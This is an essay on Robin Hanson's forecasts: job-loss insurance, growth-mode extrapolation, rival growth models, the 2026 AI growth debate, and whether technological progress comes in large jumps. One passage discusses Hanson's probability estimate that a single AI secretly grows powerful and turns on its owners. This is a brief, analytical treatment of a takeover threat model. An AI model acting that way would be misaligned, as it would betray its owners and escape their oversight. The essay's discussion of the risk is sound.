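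Hanson expects machines to take nearly all jobs eventually, and he thinks it could happen fairly suddenly. Most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so he has long suggested that they insure themselves against this. He set out a plan in a blog post after the release of ChatGPT, when he thought the insurance would be cheap because investors still considered the risk remote.

The plan needs a precise trigger. Hanson's example is that the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in less than ten years, before a set date. A financial firm would then buy a broad mix of assets, such as global index funds, and split each share into two claims. One claim becomes the full share if the event happens by the date, and the other becomes the full share if it does not. Exactly one of them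 will pay out, so together they must cost the same as the share:

price of share = price if event + price if no event

Suppose a share costs $100, investors put the chance that robots take most jobs by 2040 at 5 percent, and the share would be worth the same either way. A worker could buy the "if event" claim for about $5 and would own a $100 share if robots took most jobs by then. An investor could buy the other claim for about $95 and would make roughly 5 percent more than an ordinary shareholder if robots did not. As 2040 approached, workers would switch to claims with later dates.

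Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At that price, the policy would pay out only $30,000 of assets, or one year's wages. To replace the wage permanently at a 5 percent return, a worker would need $600,000 of assets, which would cost $6,000 a year to insure. The insurance would be much cheaper if robots made the assets far more valuable, which is plausible but uncertain.

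The trigger would also miss some large losses. US labor force participation is a little above 60 percent. If it fell to 15 percent, or took twenty years to fall to 5, most workers would have lost their jobs but the claims might never pay. People who kept working for much lower wages would get nothing either. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society, and Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. He also warned that regulations might prevent firms from selling such claims to workers.

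If people did trade the claims, their prices would provide a running forecast. Hanson proposed dividing the price of the "if event" claim by the price of the whole share, for a range of dates, to estimate when robots might take most jobs. This works only if the assets would be worth about the same whether or not the event happened. If the event made them worth three times as much, a true chance of 5 percent would give a ratio of 0.05 × 3 / (0.05 × 3 + 0.95), or about 14 percent, and anyone who read that as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk.

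## Forecasting from the growth of the world economy

Scholl and Hanson looked for a change in automation over twenty years, while Hanson based his forecast of economic growth on a record of two million years. In that record he saw the world economy switch twice to a much faster rate of growth, once with farming and once with industry. He estimated that another switch of the same size would produce an economy that doubles in weeks.

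In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson treated history as a series of growth modes, long eras in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. He measured the economy by world product, the market value of everything the world produces in a year.

### The data and the equations

Economists have direct estimates of world product for only the last century or two. DeLong (1998) extended them back a million years using population. In poor societies extra output mostly fed extra people, so population is a rough guide to production. Hanson took DeLong's series and replaced its oldest population figures with two newer estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

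His first model adds up several exponential terms:

W(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + c₃·2^(t/D₃) + c₄·2^(t/D₄)

W(t) is world product in year t. Each term is one growth mode, which doubles every D years, and c sets its size at the starting date. The slowest mode is the largest at first, but a faster one that starts out tiny eventually overtakes it. Hanson chose the constants that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of W, so that a 10 percent error counts equally in any era. The average error was 1.8 percent. A hyperbola, the standard curve for growth that keeps accelerating, had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the sum because it has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three.

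One of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious era. Hanson thought it was there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. His second model therefore combines an old mode x and a new mode y with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The power a controls how sharply the economy switches from the old mode to the new one. If a is 1, the formula is the plain sum. If a is very large, the total equals whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is instant. As a falls toward 0, the switch takes longer. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ).

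For the start of farming, the best fit has a = 2.4. The weight on farming then rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, which is fewer than three farming doublings. For industry, a is 0.094, and the same change takes about 430 years, or nearly 70 industrial doublings. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other. He prefers this model, which had an average error of 1.7 percent with three modes.

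| Model | Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest mode | Speed relative to the previous mode | Growth in world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | – | 420-fold |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270 times | 180-fold |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 9-fold |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | Over 75-fold so far |
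| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – | 480-fold |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times | 190-fold |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times | Over 580-fold so far |

In the CES model, industry does not overtake the older mode until 2020, so, oddly, many of the twentieth century's factories and offices must count as part of the "farming" mode. Hanson acknowledged this, and explained the economy's actual doubling time of about 15 years as the midpoint of a long transition to 6.3 years.

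### Extrapolating to the next mode

In the abstract of the paper's final version, Hanson wrote in round numbers that each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew a hundred times faster than the one before. A factor of 250 is about eight doublings (2⁸ = 256), which take 120 years at 15 years each. In a mode a hundred times faster, the economy would double in 15/100 of a year, or about 55 days, and become a hundred times larger every year.

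Adding 120 years to 1903, when industry became the largest mode in the sum model, gives 2023. The paper's own dates vary widely. In the sum model, the industrial mode ends in 1963, 2032 or 2066 if it lasts for as much growth as one of the three modes before it. The CES model gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when Hanson revised the paper. He then counted only the dominant mode's own growth and got 2067 and 2075. For the next mode's doubling time, the CES model gave between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, and the sum model between 18 days and four years.

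His first public version was more cautious. In a June 1998 mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the economy might change to a faster mode "within the next 50 years or so," or by around 2048, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

In Hanson's example of how such a change might look to people living through it, faster growth first becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is 6 percent above its usual rate, equivalent to a rise from 4.7 to 5.0 percent. The year before, growth is less than 0.4 percent above its usual rate. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The model predicts ordinary GDP figures until very shortly before the change, so ordinary figures in 2026 are almost no evidence against his forecast.

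### Why machines would cause it

The extrapolation doesn't depend on computers, but Hanson expects machines to cause the next transition because labor limits growth today. In a standard model where capital earns a third of all income, if an economy doubles its equipment and buildings but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 26 percent (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). If machines could do the workers' jobs too, doubling the machines would double output, and the extra output would pay for more machines. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labor very effectively.

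Growth would then depend on how quickly the economy could make new workers. A person takes about twenty years to raise and train, but a firm could copy a trained em as soon as it had a computer to run it on. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that impatience normally limits investment, because people want a good return before they will put off spending. He argued that if returns became high enough, the only limit would be how much wealth the world had to invest.

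These arguments support much faster growth, but not necessarily a doubling time of 55 days. A reader's comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes results from another of his models, in which world product grows by 4.3 percent a year without machine intelligence and 45 percent with it. The economy would then double every 18 months, which is about ten times faster than now, compared with about a hundred times faster if it doubled every 55 days.

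In Hanson's account, a new mode exists on a small scale, growing at its own fast rate, long before it affects total growth. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the economy took about a century to double. This suggests looking for the next mode among things that are small and growing very fast. The revenue of leading AI companies grew 4.8 times in 2025, a doubling time of about five months, which is within the range Hanson gave in 1998. At that rate, their revenue would double ten more times in a little over four years and be about as large as today's world economy. But Hanson warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so a few years of fast growth do not show that a sector is a new mode.

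### Drastic change and long timelines

Hanson forecast both an economy that doubles in weeks and a wait of a century or more for human-level AI by assuming that the pattern in a long record would continue. The forecasts concern different questions, although it seems odd to hold both. Veteran researchers' accounts of past progress in AI suggested that centuries of work remained, while the history of economic growth suggested that an abrupt transition was due within about a century.

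Hanson expected ems, or brain emulations, to arrive before other human-level AI because building them requires no theory of how the mind works, so slow progress in AI research would not delay them much. An em could do any mental job that the original person could, so ems would replace labor across the economy rather than in one occupation after another.

The dates still do not fit well. Hanson's median of roughly 2150 for human-level AI is about a century after the deadline he gave in 1998, and a good em would presumably count as human-level AI. He could reply that both ranges are wide, or that something other than machine intelligence might start the transition. The dates would fit better if language models reached human level soon, which would prove his timing claim wrong but allow an early test of his growth claim.

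### Two transitions and a lot of guesswork

The biggest weakness of the extrapolation is that human history contains only two earlier transitions. The sizes of those jumps in the CES model, 250 and 140 times, are similar, but that doesn't make the next one predictable. If three numbers come independently from the same unknown distribution, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the third has only a one in three chance of falling between the first two. Hanson gets a third case by including the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before human populations began to spread. He concedes that brain size is not obviously a kind of economic output.

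The predicted size of the next jump also depends on comparing growth rates by division rather than subtraction. In the sum model, farming economies grew by about 0.08 percent a year and industrial ones by 4.7 percent. If the growth rate rose by the same ratio again, the economy would double about every three months. If it rose by the same amount again, about 4.6 percentage points, the economy would grow by about 9 percent a year and take nearly eight years to double. Ratios are the natural choice for exponential growth, but they are very sensitive to the tiny growth rates of the distant past, which nobody knows accurately.

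The prehistoric figures are especially poor. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind all six main population datasets as educated guesswork. David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, checked Hanson's two replacement figures in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He explains that the first comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of living people, who may have been a small part of the population at the time. The second seems to contain an arithmetic error, since the density and land area in the original source imply 9.65 million people, not half a million. That would be more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC and would leave no growth over the intervening 740,000 years.

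Hanson's doubling time of 224,000 years for the hunting mode is close to the one implied by the older population figures he discarded. Those figures rise from 125,000 people in 1 million BC to 3.34 million in 25,000 BC, doubling about every 206,000 years. The match supports his estimate only if the older guesses are roughly right.

The modern estimates also involve guesswork. DeLong thought ordinary statistics understate growth because they miss the value of new kinds of goods, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" added an extra fourfold increase in output per person since 1800. This accounts for two of the roughly nine doublings that the CES model attributes to industry. DeLong also published a series without this adjustment, but Hanson used the adjusted one.

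Finally, a forecaster has considerable freedom in deciding what counts as a mode. Hanson's sum model needs four modes, and his CES model needs three. Roodman cites a 1947 study that dated the great upswings of human development to 4500 BC, 550 BC, 1100 and 1750. With a list like that, the jumps between modes would be more frequent and much smaller.

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. The sum model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold, and his series showed 37-fold growth. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that the models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

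The years since 2000 provide another test. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman, or grew by a factor of about 2.3 if DeLong's adjustment continued at the same pace. The sum model implies a factor of about 2.4 and the CES model, which Hanson prefers, about 2.7, so his preferred model has done worse in both tests. The tests show only that his equations can describe growth within a mode, not whether another transition is coming.

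### Growth that keeps accelerating

Roodman also took an outside view of economic history but came to a different model. His study, which he first circulated in 2020 and posted again as a preprint in May 2026, has no separate modes. Growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, because a larger economy has more people and resources for producing new ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has it. In its simplest form:

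growth rate = s·yᴮ

Here y is world product, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the economy reaches infinity after 1/(B × current growth rate) years. In a 1960 paper, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues applied the same equation to population, which they calculated would reach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026.

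Roodman added terms for depreciation and random shocks, so the model gives a probability distribution instead of a single path. With data from 10,000 BC onward, he estimated B at 0.55, which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46 percent. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, and its probability that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

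Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, rather than as a literal forecast. Output might grow enormously, most likely because of AI, or it might collapse. When he simulated an economy that uses up natural resources, output rose steeply and then fell to zero.

The model also fits the recent past badly. Growth from 1820 to 1913 was faster than it predicts, and since 1960 growth has fallen increasingly short of its predictions. From 2000 to 2019 the economy grew by about 3.6 percent a year. Putting that rate into the simple formula gives 1/(0.55 × 0.036), or about 50 years, which moves the date to around 2070. The date also changes with the data used. Using population alone gives 2175, while fitting the model to output per person implies that the explosion should have happened by 6600 BC.

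The slowdown since 1960 is a problem for Roodman but much less of one for Hanson, who expects steady growth between transitions. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* gives reasons to doubt both models. Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect a future growth explosion than people might suppose, and he finds it plausible that the industrial revolution was a "phase transition," a change from one fairly stable condition to another. That would contradict Roodman's model, which requires growth to have accelerated steadily for thousands of years beforehand. Hanson's model also describes changes of this kind, but one well-documented case is not enough to establish a series, and his evidence for the earlier change to farming is much weaker.

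Another reading of history points toward slower growth. *Additive Growth* studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. It finds that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, and that this amount increased in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. If no further increase comes, growth rates approach zero. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that the additive model beat the exponential one even when they gave the additive model a low prior probability. Economic history alone is therefore compatible with growth rates that jump suddenly, rise continuously or slowly decline.

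### The 2026 dispute

Most people arguing about AI and growth in 2026 start from AI and ask what it could do to the economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think AI's abilities are already exploding, but they expect fairly modest growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10 percent in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They cite several much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said growth could reach 10 to 15 percent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy doubling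 in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Anthropic has also published three scenarios, with annual growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026).

| Forecast or scenario | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Anthropic's most extreme scenario | 15.4% | 4.8 years |
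| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Sholto Douglas | 100% | 1 year |
| Hanson's next growth mode | About 10,000% | 55 days |

Even the boldest of the recent forecasts is far slower than Hanson's, although his is for the whole world and has no fixed date.

Moll and Imas advise people to think first about how rich they expect to be. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and most people would consider that a huge change. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times richer after 15 years and a hundred times richer after 30. They accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, but only if five conditions all hold.

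1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines make, and not on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI takes over research.

The second condition matters because GDP growth weights each sector by its share of spending. If automated industries receive only 10 percent of spending and their output grows by 50 percent a year, they add 5 percentage points to GDP growth. As their products become cheaper, their share of spending may shrink further. On the third condition, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that mass automation would raise investment's share of output and could leave a consumer market too small to reward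 further innovation.

The conditions are a useful check, but a long enough list of them can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone in 1700 could have listed many things that had to go right for an industrial revolution. Hanson similarly said of his own forecast that predictions of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

Charles Jones, an economist who studies long-run growth, explains the slow response with what he calls weak links. Output depends on many tasks, and the ones that improve least hold back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* he observes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) includes his example of the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle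 Challenger although its other parts worked.

In the extreme case, production needs every task in fixed proportion. This is Hanson's CES formula with a equal to minus infinity, where the total equals the smaller input instead of the larger. If machines take over tasks that use half of all working time, and do them instantly and for free, people move to the remaining tasks and output only doubles. Output rises tenfold if machines take over 90 percent of the work and a hundredfold if they take over 99 percent, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

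The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. In this example, automating 30 percent of the work raises output by 43 percent. Over two years that is growth of about 20 percent a year, but over fifteen years it is 2.4 percent. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which automating 30 percent of tasks can push growth above 20 percent. Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a more cautious model using data on past automation. In its fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth rises to 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that growth economists would have recognized every part of the Jones and Tonetti model ten years ago, so it is unlikely to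 persuade anyone who thinks AI is fundamentally new.

Current data cannot settle the dispute. Messer (2026) acknowledges in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that productivity statistics do not yet show the AI boom, but both sides can explain that by a delay. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that output must rise 15 percent above its previous peak to count, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough. It also cites the economist Arnold Kling, who interprets the odds as four to one against such growth. At those odds, a bet on such growth makes money on average if its probability is above 20 percent.

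Debate has not brought the two sides closer either. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster initially gave a 5 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the median AI expert gave 25 percent. After the two groups read each other's reasoning, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed at 25 percent. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) attributes the continued disagreement to weak arguments on both sides, which leave people with their initial beliefs.

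Some of those starting beliefs come from different reference classes. US output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, and growth of 15 percent seems almost incredible to anyone who starts there, but not to someone who includes the farming and industrial revolutions. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy argued that the further people take a model from the conditions it was designed for, the less they should trust its simplifications. His opponent, Tamay Besiroglu, answered that acceleration on this scale is perhaps "something of a historical norm." Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth and concluded that none was decisive, and that AI able to replace human labor broadly could plausibly make the economy grow ten times faster.

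Weak links are a stronger objection to fast growth from today's AI than to Hanson's forecast. A language model can speed up half of an office job while a person still has to do the other half. Ems could do all of it, and with good enough robots they could do manual work too. The remaining limits would be energy, materials, land and the time it takes to build things, and nobody knows whether those would allow the economy to double every 55 days or only every few years. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so they could win their bet without Hanson being wrong.

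## Whether innovation in general comes in large or small pieces

Hanson expects machine intelligence to speed up the world economy abruptly, but he thinks machine intelligence itself will come from many small improvements. He summarized his reasons in a blog post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, addressed to people who fear that one AI system could suddenly leave all others behind. The argument has four premises.

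1. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, with a big one once in a while.
2. AI is like other technologies in this respect.
3. Narrow technologies sometimes jump, but over a broad category the jumps average out.
4. "Mental tasks" is a very broad category, broader than energy, transport or shelter.

Hanson thinks it very unlikely that a few insights will suddenly give one team a machine that is better at nearly everything. That would be a bigger breakthrough than one that transformed all of transport.

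Hanson supported the first premise in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts by recalling a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The record rises unevenly, but its biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He added that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well, which spreads its effect over years. He accepts some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

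### When jumps average out

The third premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose total progress is the sum of n independent advances, whose sizes have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ (roughly, how far a typical advance is from the average). The total then has an average of nμ and a standard deviation of σ√n, so its relative spread is

σ√n / nμ = (σ/μ) / √n

If advances are so unequal that the standard deviation of their sizes is twice the average, the total of 100 advances has a relative spread of 20 percent, and the total of 10,000 has a relative spread of 2 percent. The same formula explains why Hanson thinks that a technology requiring thousands of steps would arrive close to its expected date. If the standard deviation of the time each step takes equals the average, the total time has a relative spread of 10 percent for a hundred steps in a row and about 3 percent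 for a thousand.

But the formula works only if the variance, σ², is finite. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model for very unequal quantities, the share of advances larger than x falls in proportion to 1/xᵃ. The smaller the exponent a, the more common giant advances are. The variance is finite only if a is above 2, and the average only if a is above 1. In a typical sample of n advances, the size of the kth largest is about (n/k)^(1/a). If a is 0.5 and there are 100 advances, the largest is 10,000, the second 2,500 and the third about 1,100. The largest makes up 61 percent of the total, whether there are 100 advances or a million.

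| Pareto exponent | Largest advance's share of 100 | Of 10,000 | Of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| 1.5 | 8.7% | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

At an exponent of exactly 1, the largest share shrinks, but extremely slowly. Hanson's third premise is therefore right when advances are moderately unequal, but not when they are extremely unequal.

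It also requires the advances to be independent. If the gains on any two mental tasks have a correlation of ρ, the relative spread of the total cannot fall below √ρ times the spread for a single task, however many tasks there are. With 10,000 tasks, the relative spread is a hundredth of a single task's if the gains are independent, but about half if their correlation is 0.25.

People who expect a leap in general ability usually think the gains would be correlated, because most tasks draw on a few shared abilities. In his 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a narrow task. He quotes a critic who replied that if many services need similar faculties, combining them would be more efficient. Hanson answered that Marx and Engels made the same type of mistake when they expected capitalism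 to produce a few giant firms. Firms stay smaller than that unless they have a particular reason to be big. He also expected that much more capable AI systems would need much more internal structure. Language models have since weakened his answer. One model now writes, translates, programs and proves theorems, so a better way of training it can improve all of these at once.

The same issue affects an estimate in Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He put the chance that a single AI secretly grows powerful and turns on its owners at much less than 1 percent, partly because technologies rarely advance in very large steps, rarely improve abilities broadly, and, when powerful, rarely stay secret within one project for long. If these three events were independent and each had a one in ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. A reader objected that the first two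 tend to occur together. If a very large step were certain to be broad, the chance would be one in a hundred.

### Citations

Nobody can measure the size of every advance, so Hanson looks at how often later papers cite each paper. He reasons that if a few great advances account for most of a field's progress, a few papers should get most of its citations.

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, compared citations in 14 fields. Papers with 100 citations were about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when Radicchi and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the fields followed nearly the same curve. By this measure, an aerospace paper with 20 citations (3.5 times the average) did better than a developmental biology paper with 100 (2.6 times). The shared curve is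 close to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve.

On that curve, the top 1 percent of papers receive about 12 percent of the citations and the top 10 percent receive about 44 percent. But even the most cited mathematics paper of 1999 received about 0.4 percent of the citations to that year's mathematics papers. The top paper's share was above 2 percent in only two of the 20 samples that Radicchi and colleagues list, and both had fewer than 500 papers. A lognormal distribution has a finite variance, so the averaging argument works, and the total citations to a thousand papers have a standard deviation of about 5 percent of the mean.

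Hanson concludes that citations are "not that lumpy," but this depends on what counts as lumpy. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page on his use of the word, raises the question of whether distributions this unequal are already lumpy. Some citation distributions are much more unequal than the shared curve. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that among articles by world-leading scientists, the top 1 percent received 30 percent of the citations and the bottom half received 2.7 percent. A few papers matter a great deal, but one paper rarely dominates its field, and a leap by a single AI project would require something closer to domination.

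Fields also differ more than Hanson suggested when he called citation lumpiness "field independent". *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the comparison with about 750,000 papers in 184 fields. If all fields followed one curve, about 10 percent of each field's papers would have more than 2.36 times the field's average number of citations. The actual share ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in the materials science of paper and wood. It was below 9 or above 11 percent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Most fields that were unusual in 1999 had also been unusual in 1994, so the differences were not just chance. They shrank a lot when Waltman and colleagues excluded uncited papers, as Radicchi and colleagues had done.

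*Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) finds that citation distributions match in the early years after publication but later diverge, especially for the most cited papers. This is a problem for Hanson because the top of the distribution determines whether large advances average out.

### The test for machine learning

In March 2018, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had revived the argument about jumps, Hanson said that if machine learning research had become much lumpier than research in other fields, even if only in the previous five years, its citations should be distributed more unequally than theirs. That result would count against his view, but he expected little difference. He soon added that patent values and patent citations might be even more relevant.

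Nobody appears to have published either comparison as he described it, though a few studies come close. The only computer science category in the 2008 study was cybernetics, with 704 journal papers from 1999, and it matched the shared curve. But machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and Franceschet (2009), in *The skewness of computer science*, found that citations to conference papers were more unequal than citations to journal papers. A comparison based on journals would therefore probably make computer science look more equal than it is. Franceschet also found that citations in the field as a whole had a power-law tail, meaning that the top of the distribution roughly follows a Pareto distribution.

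*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant data. It analyzes 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and measures how unequally citations are distributed with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers have equally many citations and close to 1 if a few have nearly all of them. The coefficient was steady at about 0.60 until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

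This is the kind of change that Hanson said he did not expect. If citations were lognormal, the top 1 percent of papers would have gone from about 13 percent of citations to about 19 percent. But Lu and colleagues measured computer science as a whole and did not compare its citations with those of other sciences. During the same period, AI grew from 40 percent of computer science papers to over 55 percent. If AI papers receive more citations on average than papers on theory or systems, this shift can raise inequality across computer science even if nothing changes within any one area. Hanson's test avoids this problem by dividing citations by their field's average. Even taken at face value, the increase is too small to stop jumps from averaging out. On a lognormal curve, the relative spread in total citations for a thousand papers would rise from about 6 percent to 8 percent.

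*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that a handful of papers dominate citations in computer vision and machine learning. The Transformer paper has over 20,000 citations, while no paper in the data on web search and information retrieval has many more than 150. These are raw counts, and machine learning is a much larger area, so they do not show whether it is lumpier for its size.

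Even a proper test might reveal little about the size of advances, because citations may depend on an advance's rank in its field, a possibility Hanson himself raised. One field's three best advances might be worth 10, 9 and 8, and another's 1,000, 9 and 8. If researchers always cite the best paper most and the second best somewhat less, both fields will have the same citation curve. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted to see evidence for it. But the similarity between fields is a reason for suspicion, since it could mean either that crystallography and machine learning are about equally lumpy or that citation counts don't reflect the difference. Researchers are also more likely to cite a paper that others have already cited, which would make citations unequal even if all advances were the same size.

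Companies also keep some of their AI research secret, so a large advance might never appear in citation data. When readers made this point, Hanson replied that the people impressed by recent progress were pointing to published results, which was a fair answer in 2018.

### AI Impacts' search for jumps

AI Impacts avoided these problems by measuring technologies directly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) examines 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts 2019). They looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the results give a rough upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

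AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years of progress and large if it was worth at least a hundred. It also called a jump robust if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

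Of the 88 substantial jumps found, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, some of which caused jumps in more than one trend.

| Event | Measure | Change | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 meters | Over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 5 times the weight of any earlier ship | About 400 |
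| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Over a week to a few hours | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | A working cable after eight years without one | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | About 1 mile to 25 miles | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 4 times the fastest liner | 351 |
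| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Far beyond earlier bridges | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 2 to 4,500 times TNT | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Hours to under half an hour | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | Above 90 kelvin, from a theoretical limit of about 30 | 140 |

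Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress, and for only 38 percent even in the trends that had one. This supports Hanson's first premise, especially since the researchers had gone looking for jumps. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, judged that 12 of 50 technologies had big jumps and guessed that a third of these, or 8 percent of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

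Large jumps are still common enough to matter. In an earlier assessment, AI Impacts had verified only about five substantial jumps and called the chance of one in any particular case "quite low". In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Each trend averaged one large robust jump per thousand years, which implies about a 5 percent chance of one in the next fifty years. The choice of trends makes this figure too high for an ordinary technology, but most of the jumps happened after 1800, so the modern rate may be higher than the historical average.

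AI Impacts found far more jumps in features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well the product does its main job. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, while the six performance trends averaged 0.3 and had no large ones. Several of the record-breakers were not much use. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable worked for only about a month, and it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast. An engineer can often make one feature extreme by sacrificing the others. General mental ability is more like overall performance, where jumps were rare, although six trends are not many to judge from.

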